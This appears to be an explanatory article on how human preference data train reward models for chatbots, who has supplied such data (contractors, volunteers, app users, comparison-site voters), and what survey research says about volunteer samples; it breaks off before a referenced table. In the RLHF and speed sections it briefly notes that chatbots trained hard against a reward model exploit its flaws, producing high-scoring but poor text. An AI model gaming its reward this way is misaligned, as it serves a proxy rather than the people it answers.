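# Who supplies the human preference data that AI companies buy

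## How comparisons between answers become a reward model, and who has made them

Preference data are records of people choosing the better of two or more outputs from an AI model, or rating them. Companies that build chatbots use these records late in training, once a model can write fluent text, to push it toward answers people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model called the reward model learns from the records to predict which output people would prefer. The chatbot then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater is anyone who supplies a judgment, whether for money, some other reward or nothing, and a rater pool is everyone whose judgments are in one dataset.

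For years most raters were contractors or crowdworkers. Companies now also gather judgments through consumer channels such as apps, games and websites where visitors vote between models. Whether it matters who the raters are depends largely on what happens to their judgments afterward.

### From a choice to a dataset

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is three short steps. Answer B is longer and opens with the chemistry of tannins. A rater sees the question and both answers, and picks A.

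In practice, raters usually do more than that. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed raters four to nine outputs at a time. The rater scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of four outputs contains six and a ranking of nine contains 36. Anthropic's early interface looked more like ordinary chat. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters talk with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply the rater picked.

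Most of this detail never reaches the reward model. Anthropic's raters used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. OpenAI's team dropped ties. The resulting table has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer in each row. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes training on such pairs as the common practice. He also points out that both answers can be wrong, in which case the chosen one is just the one the rater found less bad.

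### One score for everybody

The reward model turns this table into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, so that a prompt and an answer go in and a score comes out. The link between scores and votes is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is σ(1), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. With a three-point lead, they should pick it about 95 times in 100.

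The idea underneath is that each answer has a hidden strength p, and that A's chance of winning is its share of the total, p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing p as e^r gives the formula above. Only the gap between scores matters, as Lambert notes: add ten points to every answer and no prediction changes. (Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero point themselves. They set it so that answers written by their own raters scored zero on average.)

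For each comparison, the computer calculates the probability that the reward model's current scores gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the scores gave A a 73% chance and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty across the dataset, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. A modest number of raters can have a large effect because the adjustment also changes the scores of text that no rater has seen. If raters keep choosing short, practical answers, such answers will score higher on questions about tax returns as well as on questions about jumpers.

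The score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging, so fitting the formula to pooled votes gives each answer one score for everybody. Where raters disagree, the fit finds the gap between scores that best reproduces the overall split, and two groups with opposite tastes can produce the same gap as one group of undecided raters. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists what this one number has to absorb: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. He considers the formulation imperfect because people's preferences shift over time and with the framing of the question. It is still very common. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes many alignment datasets as assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

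Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's raters agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single person judge most of its comparisons. For those comparisons, nobody can tell from the dataset whether people would be divided or nearly all pick the same answer.

### Training against the score

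The last step changes the chatbot itself. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a chatbot that trains hard enough against it can end up producing text that scores well and reads badly. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then maximises

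average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. β sets the strength of the pull back toward the start, and a smaller β allows a larger shift. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the exact effect of β for an ideal training run. Under this objective, the best possible model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the jumper example, A leads B by one point. If the starting model gave only these two answers, equally often, the trained model would give A about 73% of the time with β = 1, the same as the split among the raters, and 88% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A would be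 about 22,000 to one.

When 73% of raters prefer one answer, the trained model can end up giving it almost every time. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal case, but they still push the model toward the majority's answer. At a low β, the answer that a quarter of the raters preferred may almost never appear, which makes it more important who was in the majority.

The penalty is becoming less common in some kinds of training. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, leave it out. He links the change to the growth of training on tasks where a program can check the result, because such checks are much harder to exploit than a reward model. Developers still use preferences for questions that no program can check, such as which of two explanations is kinder or clearer.

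### Who the early raters were

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The team favoured candidates whose judgments matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The contractors therefore leaned toward the views of OpenAI's staff before they had produced any training data. For legal reasons, the team could not select candidates by demographics, so it asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

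Nineteen of the raters later answered a voluntary survey. Half were men, almost three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people, and Americans made up 17%.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligns a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". They included in that group the raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and the customers who supplied most of the prompts. Those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

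They also ran an early test of whether the results depended on the particular raters. A second set of raters, who had contributed no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on data from four fifths of the original raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose data they were trained on. This is good evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the second set came from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, so the test has little bearing on people those vendors do not reach.

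Anthropic began with crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and restricted the work to people in the United States with a good record on the site. At first, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues vetted these prolific workers on how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The demographic figures cover 115 general workers, 82% of whom were White, and a select group of 28, of whom 68% were White and none were over 54.

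At DeepMind, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) also used participants from only one country for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. All were residents of the United Kingdom whose first language was English; 54% were women, 81% were White and 72% were under 45.

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open rival to ChatGPT, tried to do without paid raters. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies in 35 languages and added about 460,000 quality ratings. Points and leaderboards motivated them, and some of a reply's points depended on how other volunteers ranked it. The volunteers ranked replies written by people rather than by models, which the researchers suspect is one reason RLHF helped their models less than it had helped OpenAI's.

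Anyone could contribute to the project, but of the 270 contributors who answered a survey on its Discord server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey probably over-represents the most active members, as Köpf and colleagues say, but a small number of very active contributors also produced a significant share of the dataset. Spanish was the most common language after English because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had promoted the project to their followers.

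These pools are old for the field but still among the best documented. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies. He found nothing from OpenAI about its raters after InstructGPT. Anthropic later mentions "several data work platforms" without describing the workers, and Google makes general statements about diversity and good sourcing practice. Companies still buy the data in large amounts. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a vendor at around $500,000 for about six weeks of deliveries, and adds that the mix of human and AI judgments used for the latest models is unknown.

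Consumer channels would replace or supplement pools like these with far larger ones. Supporters argue that collecting judgments from many app users and site visitors widens the set of people whose values count. Survey researchers, who have dealt with large volunteer samples before, object that size does not correct for who chooses to take part. Others object on grounds of consent, because a person who taps through a task to skip an advertisement, or a pupil who is given one as schoolwork, may not understand what the answer is for or feel free to refuse. Some doubt that the choice of raters matters much, now that companies also rely on written principles, expert raters and AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgments instead of a person.

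## The case for collecting feedback in apps, games and comparison sites

The early contractor pools were small partly because a company had to find, screen and pay every rater. Companies that collect feedback through apps, games and comparison sites skip most of that work by asking people who are already playing a game or trying out a chatbot. They usually offer these people something other than a wage.

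### Tasks in place of advertisements

Rapidata, a company in Zurich, puts feedback tasks in the advertising slots of mobile apps. At an advertising break in a game, a player can watch the usual video or spend a few seconds judging the output of an AI model. The apps include Duolingo and Candy Crush, according to VentureBeat, which covered the company's $8.5 million funding round in February 2026. Jason Corkill, Rapidata's founder, said then that 50% to 60% of users choose the task.

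Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) describe such a session in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, a large study of image generators they ran for their employer, Rapidata. The rater sees two images under a question such as "Which image do you prefer?", taps one and goes on to the next pair. A session has up to three of these choices and takes 12.5 seconds on average. The text appears in the phone's language. Anyone who answers faster than a set minimum has to wait five seconds before continuing, and anyone who fails a check question, which has an obvious right answer, may lose access.

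Rapidata also keeps a trust score for each rater. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026) explains that new raters start with questions whose answers the company knows, and that the company mixes in more of these questions later. The score corrects for lucky guesses. Customers receive each answer with the rater's current score, so they can discount or discard answers from unreliable raters. Rapidata tracks raters by an anonymous ID and does not collect their identities.

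AI companies pay for the feedback. In November 2026, Rapidata's prices started at $4 per 1,000 responses. Teikari, who works there, describes this as a payment for distribution, meaning for getting the task onto people's screens. The raters receive no money, but answering lets them skip the advertisement.

Datapoint AI offers a similar trade. In its undated announcement, *Introducing Datapoint*, the company promises app owners more revenue per advertising slot, users something more engaging than a video ad, and AI companies labels at a tenth of the traditional cost. The announcement includes no measurements to support these claims.

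An academic experiment provides better evidence that people will label data in return for rewards. In *TruEyes*, Sudar, Froehlich and Alt (2022) built labelling tasks into a copy of a mobile game and randomly assigned 300 people to three groups. One group labelled 50 images in a web browser, as crowdworkers normally do. Another played the game for ten minutes and, after losing a round, could label images to earn five bonus points and keep playing. The third had to label images at intervals, with no reward.

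Of the 100 people who had a choice, 72 took on at least one task. Their median accuracy was 80%, against 82% in the browser group and 84% among the players who had no choice. The three groups' average accuracy did not differ significantly. Players took a median of three to four seconds per label, compared with more than six in the browser group. They rated their preference for such tasks over normal advertisements at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

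These results make Corkill's figure believable but don't confirm it. All 300 participants were paid Mechanical Turk workers, and the players had instructions to score as high as they could. People who open a game to pass the time may care less about five bonus points.

Zhou (2024), in *GameLabel-10K*, tested the idea on ordinary players of Armchair Commander, a historical strategy game for phones. Games of this kind often reward players for watching advertisements, and Zhou and the game's developer let players compare images instead. After reading that their answers would go into a study, players saw a prompt and two images from the generator Flux Schnell, and picked the better one. The comparisons came in sets of five. Some were check questions, in which one image came from an entirely different prompt, and players earned more in-game currency for getting more of these right. Players who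 did badly on them permanently lost access to the comparisons and went back to watching advertisements.

In three weeks, 188 players gave more than 16,000 answers. About 6,000 of these were to check questions, which left just under 10,000 usable labels. The average player got 74% of the check questions right, where guessing would get 50%. Because weak players soon lost access, the average label came from someone who got 83% right. Zhou suspects that many players did not read the prompts closely. An early version let players declare a tie, but some did so by default, even when one image was clearly better.

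The work was also unevenly spread. Sixteen players gave nearly half the answers, and one labelled more than 2,000 images. Anthropic's first crowd had the same problem. Even when millions of people could do a task, a small group of enthusiasts may do much of it.

Zhou then trained Flux Schnell further on the images that players preferred. The new version followed prompts more closely, but its pictures looked worse, which Zhou attributes to training a generator on generated images. Zhou published example pictures as evidence of both changes, but no measurements. GameLabel-10K shows that a game can produce usable labels. It doesn't show whether a game reaches people whom contractors don't, because Zhou stored only an anonymous ID and the answers for each player.

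### Free models in exchange for votes

Comparison sites attract people who want to use AI models anyway. The largest, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into public rankings, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

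Arena's visitors use the site for free and are not paid for their feedback. According to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, they come to try unreleased models. Since September 2025 Arena has sold AI companies a service called AI Evaluations, which gives a detailed breakdown of how a customer's model does with Arena's visitors. Annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income is not guaranteed. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

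LMArena, as the company was then called, reported 50 million votes in its January 2026 post *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. By June, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. (Asplund gives a figure of 5 million people a month.) Angelopoulos's figures work out to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations on the site don't produce a vote.

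Arena mainly sells measurement, and votes on the site are not necessarily used to train reward models. But measurement and training are hard to separate. Arena has released 145,000 comparisons that anyone can use. A lab can also test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and launch the one that does best, so voters can shape the product without contributing any training data. Angelopoulos says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply paid raters.

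Design Arena, another comparison site, sells preference data and private evaluations to labs. Sacra estimates that the site's annualised revenue was $60 million in July 2026, a year after it launched with eight models and about 3,000 users. By August it had around 5.3 million users. The site is free to use, and most of its revenue comes from a few large customers.

Yupp paid its raters in cash. It opened to the public in June 2025, after raising $33 million, and offered more than 500 models. Users spent credits to send a prompt, saw two answers side by side, picked one and gave reasons. In return they got a digital scratch card, usually worth from zero to 250 credits (25 cents). They could withdraw up to $10 a day and $50 a month. In *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a Tom's Guide reviewer made $6 in about half an hour but put the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour. She also noticed that she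 earned more when she ticked more feedback options.

Yupp's main investor, a16z crypto, made a case based on fairness as well as scale. Its *Investing in Yupp* says that people who give feedback rarely learn whether or how companies use it, and seldom see any benefit. Yupp was to record each choice as a digitally signed packet of data, so that users could claim a reward for it, AI companies could check where it came from, and both could audit the market.

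The business announced on 31 March 2026, less than a year after its launch, that it was closing. It had 1.3 million users, millions of judgments a month and several paying labs, according to *Paid to use AI*, Nico's post-mortem for the startup newsletter Failory. YesPress quotes co-founder Pankaj Gupta as writing that "the future is not just models but agentic systems", meaning systems that carry out whole tasks with tools and memory. Choosing between two chat answers matters less when people want a task done. Nico adds that labs had moved much of their spending from broad consumer feedback to specialists, such as people with doctorates.

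Yupp's closure weakens the claim that AI companies cannot get enough of ordinary people's opinions, but labs evidently still pay for consumers' votes, at least to test models they have already trained. Arena more than tripled its revenue between December and June, and Yupp closed in the middle of that period. Arena was also quick to follow the shift that Gupta described. Its Agent Mode, which ranks models on longer tasks, had more than 5 million turns a month by June 2026, a month after launch.

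### Chatbots that advertisers help to pay for

Advertising can also fund feedback by helping to pay for the chatbot itself. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. ChatGPT users can give any answer a thumbs up or down, and they are sometimes asked to choose between two answers, as Yupp's users were every time. Advertisers cover part of the cost of the service, and OpenAI gets judgments on real questions without buying them from a vendor.

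Whether a conversation can be used for training by default depends more on the type of account than on whether the user pays. Under its 2025 data policy, OpenAI could train on conversations from individual accounts, free or paid, unless the user opted out. By default, it could not train on conversations from business, enterprise and education accounts. A thumbs up or down allowed OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out. Similarly, in August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its free and individual paid plans for permission to train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on", but excluded business, government and education customers.

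With these defaults, a company that trains on its own users' feedback gets most of that feedback from people with personal chatbot accounts. The data leaves out much of what people do with AI at work.

### Reach beyond the contractor hubs

The main argument for consumer channels is that they reach people whom contractor pools miss. Early contractor pools drew heavily on a few countries, as InstructGPT's did on the Philippines and Bangladesh. Rapidata made wider reach its selling point early on. In a 2024 listing for 4YFN, a startup fair, it criticised the AI industry for relying on repetitive labour in low-cost countries.

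How many people Rapidata reaches is unclear. In November 2026, its homepage listed over 32 million people in one answer and over 10 million in another. VentureBeat reported 15 to 20 million at the time of the funding round, while Rapidata (2026) claimed in its press release to reach "tens of millions of users globally each day". Some of these figures may count everyone who could see a task, and others only people the company has vetted. Even the lowest figure is far higher than the 40 or so contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT.

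Angelopoulos makes the case for Arena by comparing it to a democracy, in which "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". He tells users that their votes are "guiding AI towards your values". The comparison is generous, because election observers can use the list of eligible voters to see which groups did not vote. Arena has no such list, so nobody knows whom its visitors represent.

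Rapidata has done more than its rivals to try to support the claim with data. For their 2024 study, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen had each of four image generators (DALL-E 3, Flux.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) make four images for each of 282 prompts. They paired every image with the 12 that the other generators had made from the same prompt, which gave 96 pairs per prompt and 27,072 in total. For every pair they collected 26 votes on each of three questions: which image the rater preferred, which looked more plausible, and which fitted the caption better. In a few days they collected more than two million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries.

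They then used the Bradley–Terry model to give each generator a score. On preference, Flux.1 came first with 29.86 and Stable Diffusion last with 21.99. (An error spoiled 19 of Stable Diffusion's prompts, so its scores are probably a little too low.) Flux.1's expected share of the votes against Stable Diffusion is its share of their combined score:

29.86 / (29.86 + 21.99) ≈ 0.58

Raters preferred the best generator to the worst about 58% of the time. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney were practically tied, with scores of 24.17 and 23.98. Each pairing of generators had more than 100,000 votes on each question, so chance had little effect on the results. But with gaps this small, a somewhat different mix of raters could reorder the middle of the table, and more votes from the same mix would not reveal this.

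Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen call their benchmark "truly representative" and write that the raters' demographics "reflect the world population". However, they compare the raters with the world population only by continent. Africa was over-represented and Europe slightly so, while North America and Asia were under-represented. They suggest that the shortfall in North America matters less because its culture is close to Europe's. They also chart the raters' self-reported age and gender, but don't compare these to anything. More raters were young than old. Men and women were about equally common, but a large share of raters chose another category or gave no answer.

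The study is good evidence that tasks in apps reach far more countries than the contractor pools did, but weak evidence that the people who answer are typical of their countries. It includes no figures on income, education, religion or politics, and a pool can match each continent's share of the world's population and still consist mostly of young people in cities who play games on their phones.

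A wide network also lets customers choose who answers, and Rapidata's customers can select people by country, language or demographic group. Lily Clifford, the head of the voice company Rime, told VentureBeat that her firm used to combine vendors and surveys country by country, and can now get listeners in Sweden, Serbia or the United States within days. This is an improvement over a fixed team of contractors for a company that wants to know how a Serbian voice sounds to Serbians, even if the listeners are not a representative sample of Serbia.

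### People who are free to say no

Supporters also think that volunteers give more honest answers. Paid workers earn more by finishing sooner and have a reason to guess what the customer wants to hear. Teikari thinks Rapidata's raters have less reason to game the system because the company doesn't pay them. On its homepage, Rapidata claims that voluntary participation produces "more natural" responses.

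Some academic work also supports this approach. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) argues that relying on pay erodes people's own motivation and, with it, the quality of their contributions. It proposes making participation voluntary and meaningful. An ad-replacement task is more clearly voluntary than meaningful. People who choose it may be curious about AI, or they may just want to get back to the game. One of the TruEyes players found the tasks easy except when rushing to return to playing.

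A channel that pays no wages can still give people incentives. Armchair Commander's players earned in-game currency, Yupp's users earned credits, and Rapidata's raters avoid an advertisement. Experiments are needed to show how such rewards affect the answers.

A stronger argument is that spreading the work over thousands of people keeps any one of them from tiring. Sudar and colleagues point to research showing that long batches of repetitive labelling tire workers and make their answers worse. In a test that Teikari ran in 2026, the median Rapidata rater gave three answers. The press has often described contract labelling as badly paid and even exploitative, and a few taps during a game are a lighter burden than a day of labelling.

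Sudar and colleagues also think labelling tasks are fairer to app users than advertisements. Advertisers have an interest in collecting as much data as they can about the people who see their advertisements, whereas a labelling task can pay for a free app without that incentive. In their experiment, twenty players described the tasks as interesting and ten liked that they were shorter than normal advertisements, but one said he would much rather have a break than a task.

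### Speed

Corkill got the idea for Rapidata while studying robotics and computer vision at ETH Zurich. If a project needed more code, he could work longer nights, but if it needed people to label data, he had to hire someone and wait for weeks.

Rapidata now advertises more than 8,000 answers a minute. At that rate, it could match the output of OpenAssistant's volunteer raters in about an hour. Teikari's test came close to the advertised speed, collecting 15,000 answers in about two minutes.

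Such speed could change how companies train models. Developers normally collect a batch of judgments before they train. Corkill told VentureBeat that a few customers have connected Rapidata directly to a training run. The training software sends the model's outputs to raters' phones, and the raters' choices come back in time to adjust the model during the run. According to VentureBeat, about 5,500 people a minute could give feedback this way in early 2026.

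New human judgments are attractive because they would expose a chatbot that has begun to exploit flaws in its reward model. Rapidata's slogan is "A reward you can't hack. Humans." This is an overstatement, since people fall for flattery and confident mistakes, but they don't share the flaws of a reward model whose training ended weeks ago.

Corkill makes a similar argument against replacing raters with AI models that simulate public opinion. Society keeps changing, he says, so a simulation might match it for a few months and then fall behind. He also expects AI systems to become customers for human feedback. In his example, an AI that designs cars surveys 25,000 people in France about a shape and revises the design within hours.

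People can only answer quickly if they can take in the question quickly. Rapidata does not recommend its service for medical or legal review, or for hour-long surveys. TruEyes, GameLabel-10K and Rapidata's two-million-vote study all used images, which a person can compare at a glance. Reading two 300-word chatbot answers takes more than two minutes, several times as long as a whole session in Rapidata's study. The published results therefore support the method much better for images than for the text comparisons used to train InstructGPT.

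### What a judgment costs

Price is the easiest advantage to check. Teikari gave the same 300 questions to Rapidata's raters and to workers on Prolific, which pays a standing panel of people for their time. Each question had a short text and two images, one of which matched it. Some questions involved recognising an object, and others required a careful look, such as counting ducks. On Prolific, 150 people gave 3,000 answers, nearly all of them within ten minutes. Rapidata collected 15,000 answers from 5,103 people.

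The table compares Teikari's prices with those from two other sources. The minimum for Mechanical Turk comes from its competitor Prolific. The figure for GameLabel-10K is the advertising revenue the game's developer lost, about $8 in total.

| Where the answers come from | Cost of 1,000 answers | What the rater gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, in Teikari's test (August 2026) | $76 | About £25.67 an hour |
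| Mechanical Turk, lowest price allowed (undated) | $12 | 1 cent per task |
| Rapidata, in Teikari's test (August 2026) | $4 | No advertisement to watch |
| GameLabel-10K (2024) | About $0.50 | In-game currency |

Part of the 19-fold price gap between Prolific and Rapidata comes from the wage Teikari chose. He paid Prolific's recommended £19.40 an hour, and the panel worked faster than expected, which raised the actual hourly rate. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour plus a fee, the same answers would have cost something like $25 per 1,000, about six times Rapidata's price. The figure for GameLabel-10K is low because it excludes the cost of building the system and any effect of giving away free currency on the game's other income.

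Lambert puts a smaller data contract at $500,000, which would buy 125 million answers at the starting price of $4 per 1,000. Rapidata's homepage has a testimonial from an unnamed image lab that orders more than 100 million annotations a month, which would cost about $400,000 at that price.

Rapidata's cheaper answers were less accurate. Its raters were right 91.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% for Prolific's workers. An error rate of 8.4% would result if about one answer in six were a guess, since a guess between two images is right half the time. Teikari's solution is to ask more people and take the majority answer. The majority of five Rapidata answers, which cost 2 cents in total, was more reliable than one Prolific answer at 7.6 cents. To get 1,000 labels that were at least 99.5% accurate, a customer would pay $28 on Rapidata and $228 on Prolific.

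That calculation works because every question in the test had a correct answer, so careless mistakes cancel out as the votes add up. Not every preference question has a correct answer. If two out of seven people pick a blunt answer over a gentle one, a majority vote discards their choice whether they tapped without looking or really like bluntness.

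## The survey researcher's objection: large volunteer samples and their record

A majority vote can remove careless mistakes, but it can't correct a bias in who answers. If people who like blunt answers are more willing to take a feedback task, they will be just as overrepresented in another million votes from the same apps.

Survey researchers have run into this problem since the 1930s, usually after someone found a cheap way to reach many people. They call a pool like Rapidata's or Arena's a volunteer sample, meaning that its members chose to take part and nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so researchers can calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. They can run the same calculation on volunteers, but it doesn't account for whatever made those people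 volunteer.

### Postcards and quotas

In 1936 the Literary Digest, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections, polled ten million people by postcard. More than two million replied, with 1,293,669 choosing the Republican, Alf Landon, and 972,897 choosing President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine forecast that Landon would win with 57% of the vote, but Roosevelt won by 60.8% to 36.5%. The poll was still good business for the magazine. Newspapers covered the results prominently and every ballot came with a subscription form, according to History Matters, a teaching site that reproduces the magazine's report.

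George Gallup, who was just starting his polling organisation, forecast a Roosevelt win from a sample of 50,000. He also forecast the Digest's result. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* describes how he polled 3,000 people and concluded that the magazine would put Roosevelt at 44%. The Digest's two million replies produced nearly the same wrong figure, 43%.

The usual explanation is that the magazine took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, at a time when people with telephones and cars were mostly well off and Republican. Lusinchi argues instead, in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, that the people on the list could have picked the right winner, and that the poll failed because of who sent the ballots back. The magazine had a clue in its own returns, where about 51% of respondents said they had voted Republican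 in 1932, compared with only 40% of actual voters, according to a statistics textbook from Runestone Academy.

Arena is the closest modern equivalent to the Digest poll because it has a very large number of votes, and those votes also promote the business that collects them.

Gallup and his competitors used quota samples. An interviewer had to find a set number of people of each type, such as older women or young working men, but could choose the individuals. This worked well enough in 1936, but in 1948 the polls pointed to Thomas Dewey and Harry Truman won. The pollsters had also stopped interviewing too early, so quotas were only partly to blame. Rothschild and Konitzer (2018), in *Random Device Engagement (RDE) with Organic Samples*, explain that recruiters fill each quota with the people who are easiest to reach, and those people tend to be unusually interested in politics. The sample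 then matches the population on age and sex but differs from it on what the poll is trying to measure.

The same weakness applies when AI companies order raters by country, because a quota of 500 Brazilians doesn't affect which Brazilians the apps reach.

### Free internet in return for answers

American pollsters turned to probability samples after that, first by visiting people's homes and later by dialling random telephone numbers. Good probability samples are expensive. One round of the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey conducted in person, costs about $5 million, or roughly $3 per person per question, according to Goel, Obeng and Rothschild in *Online, Opt-in Surveys*. Telephone polls cost less, but their response rates fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012.

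Knowledge Networks, which two Stanford political scientists founded in 1998, tried to survey randomly selected people online when many homes had no internet connection. The company telephoned randomly chosen households and offered them a device for getting online and free internet access in return for answering surveys regularly. Its panel still exists as Ipsos's KnowledgePanel.

An ad-replacement task is a similar exchange, since the rater gets part of a free service in return for a little attention. But Knowledge Networks chose the households first and then used the free connection to persuade them to join, including people who would never have looked for a survey. Rapidata makes its offer to whoever is playing the game. Survey researchers object to selecting people this way, not particularly to rewarding them.

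### Panels, rivers and walls

Most online polling did not use random samples. No list of internet users exists from which to draw one, which Pew Research Center (2016) calls the one fundamental problem of surveying people online. Pollsters who wanted fast, cheap results used volunteers instead. By 2020, these opt-in polls accounted for more than 80% of the public polls that tracked such things as the president's approval rating, according to Pew Research Center's newsletter *Methods* (2020).

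The large volunteer surveys found their respondents in several ways, including through opt-in web panels, which are standing lists of people who have signed up to take surveys for small rewards. Prolific is one such panel, and Yupp attracted people on similar terms.

River sampling recruits people without a list, through a banner advertisement or link on a website they are visiting. They answer one survey and move on. Rothschild and Konitzer complain that the pollster cannot recognise the device, and so cannot tell when someone answers twice to improve the odds of winning a prize. Comparison sites similarly get their votes from passing visitors, though these are a narrower group than the readers of a news site.

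Google Consumer Surveys, which began in 2012, made readers answer a question before they could go on reading an online article, so people called it a survey wall. Google later promised "a representative sample of thousands of responses in as little as 48 hours". Google's *Research that's fast and accurate, at the same time* describes testing new markets with questions whose answers were already known from government statistics, such as whether people had ever been diagnosed with asthma. That is a sensible test, though the description comes from sales material. A wall also has an advantage over a panel because it reaches people who came for something else and have no interest in surveys. OpenAI gets some of the same benefit when it interrupts a ChatGPT user with two answers and asks which is better.

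### Polls inside phone games

The closest forerunner of the ad-replacement task is Pollfish, a service that pays app developers to show surveys inside their apps. Players who answer can get something useful in the game. In Rothschild and Konitzer's example, a Harry Potter game gives them energy points, which they need to keep playing. Rapidata's arrangement is very nearly the same, with two pictures in place of the survey question.

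They named the method random device engagement, after random digit dialling, and recommended it over every alternative. They were not neutral, since Pollfish published their paper and Konitzer had co-founded PredictWise, a polling company that relied on the method. By their figures, it cost a tenth as much as a telephone poll and a quarter as much as a web panel. Pollsters could also recognise a device by its advertising ID, which made it harder for one person to answer under several accounts.

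Despite the name, the sample isn't random in the statistical sense, and Rothschild and Konitzer say so in a document meant to sell the method. They add that no modern method gives every respondent a known chance of selection. They also admit to a problem that any company working through advertising networks may have. The networks use data they don't share to show surveys to users who are likely to respond. If the traits that make those users likely to respond also affect their answers, the pollster can't correct for it.

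Konitzer, Eckman and Rothschild (2016) had argued earlier, in *Mobile as Survey Mode*, that surveys in apps differ from web surveys in whom they reach and who declines, and so need to be studied separately. The pool of respondents has changed since then. According to Prodege's *How the Pollfish Methodology works*, Pollfish, now part of Prodege, combines people in apps with members of Prodege's reward communities, who collect points for surveys and other activities. Customers may therefore learn little about today's respondents from accuracy tests done in the 2010s.

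### How accurate volunteer samples have been

Pew Research Center ran the most thorough recent test in 2021. It gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three samples came from panels that recruit by post from randomly chosen addresses, and three came from opt-in suppliers. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared the results with 28 official measures on topics such as employment, health and voting. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports the average errors shown in the first row of the table below.

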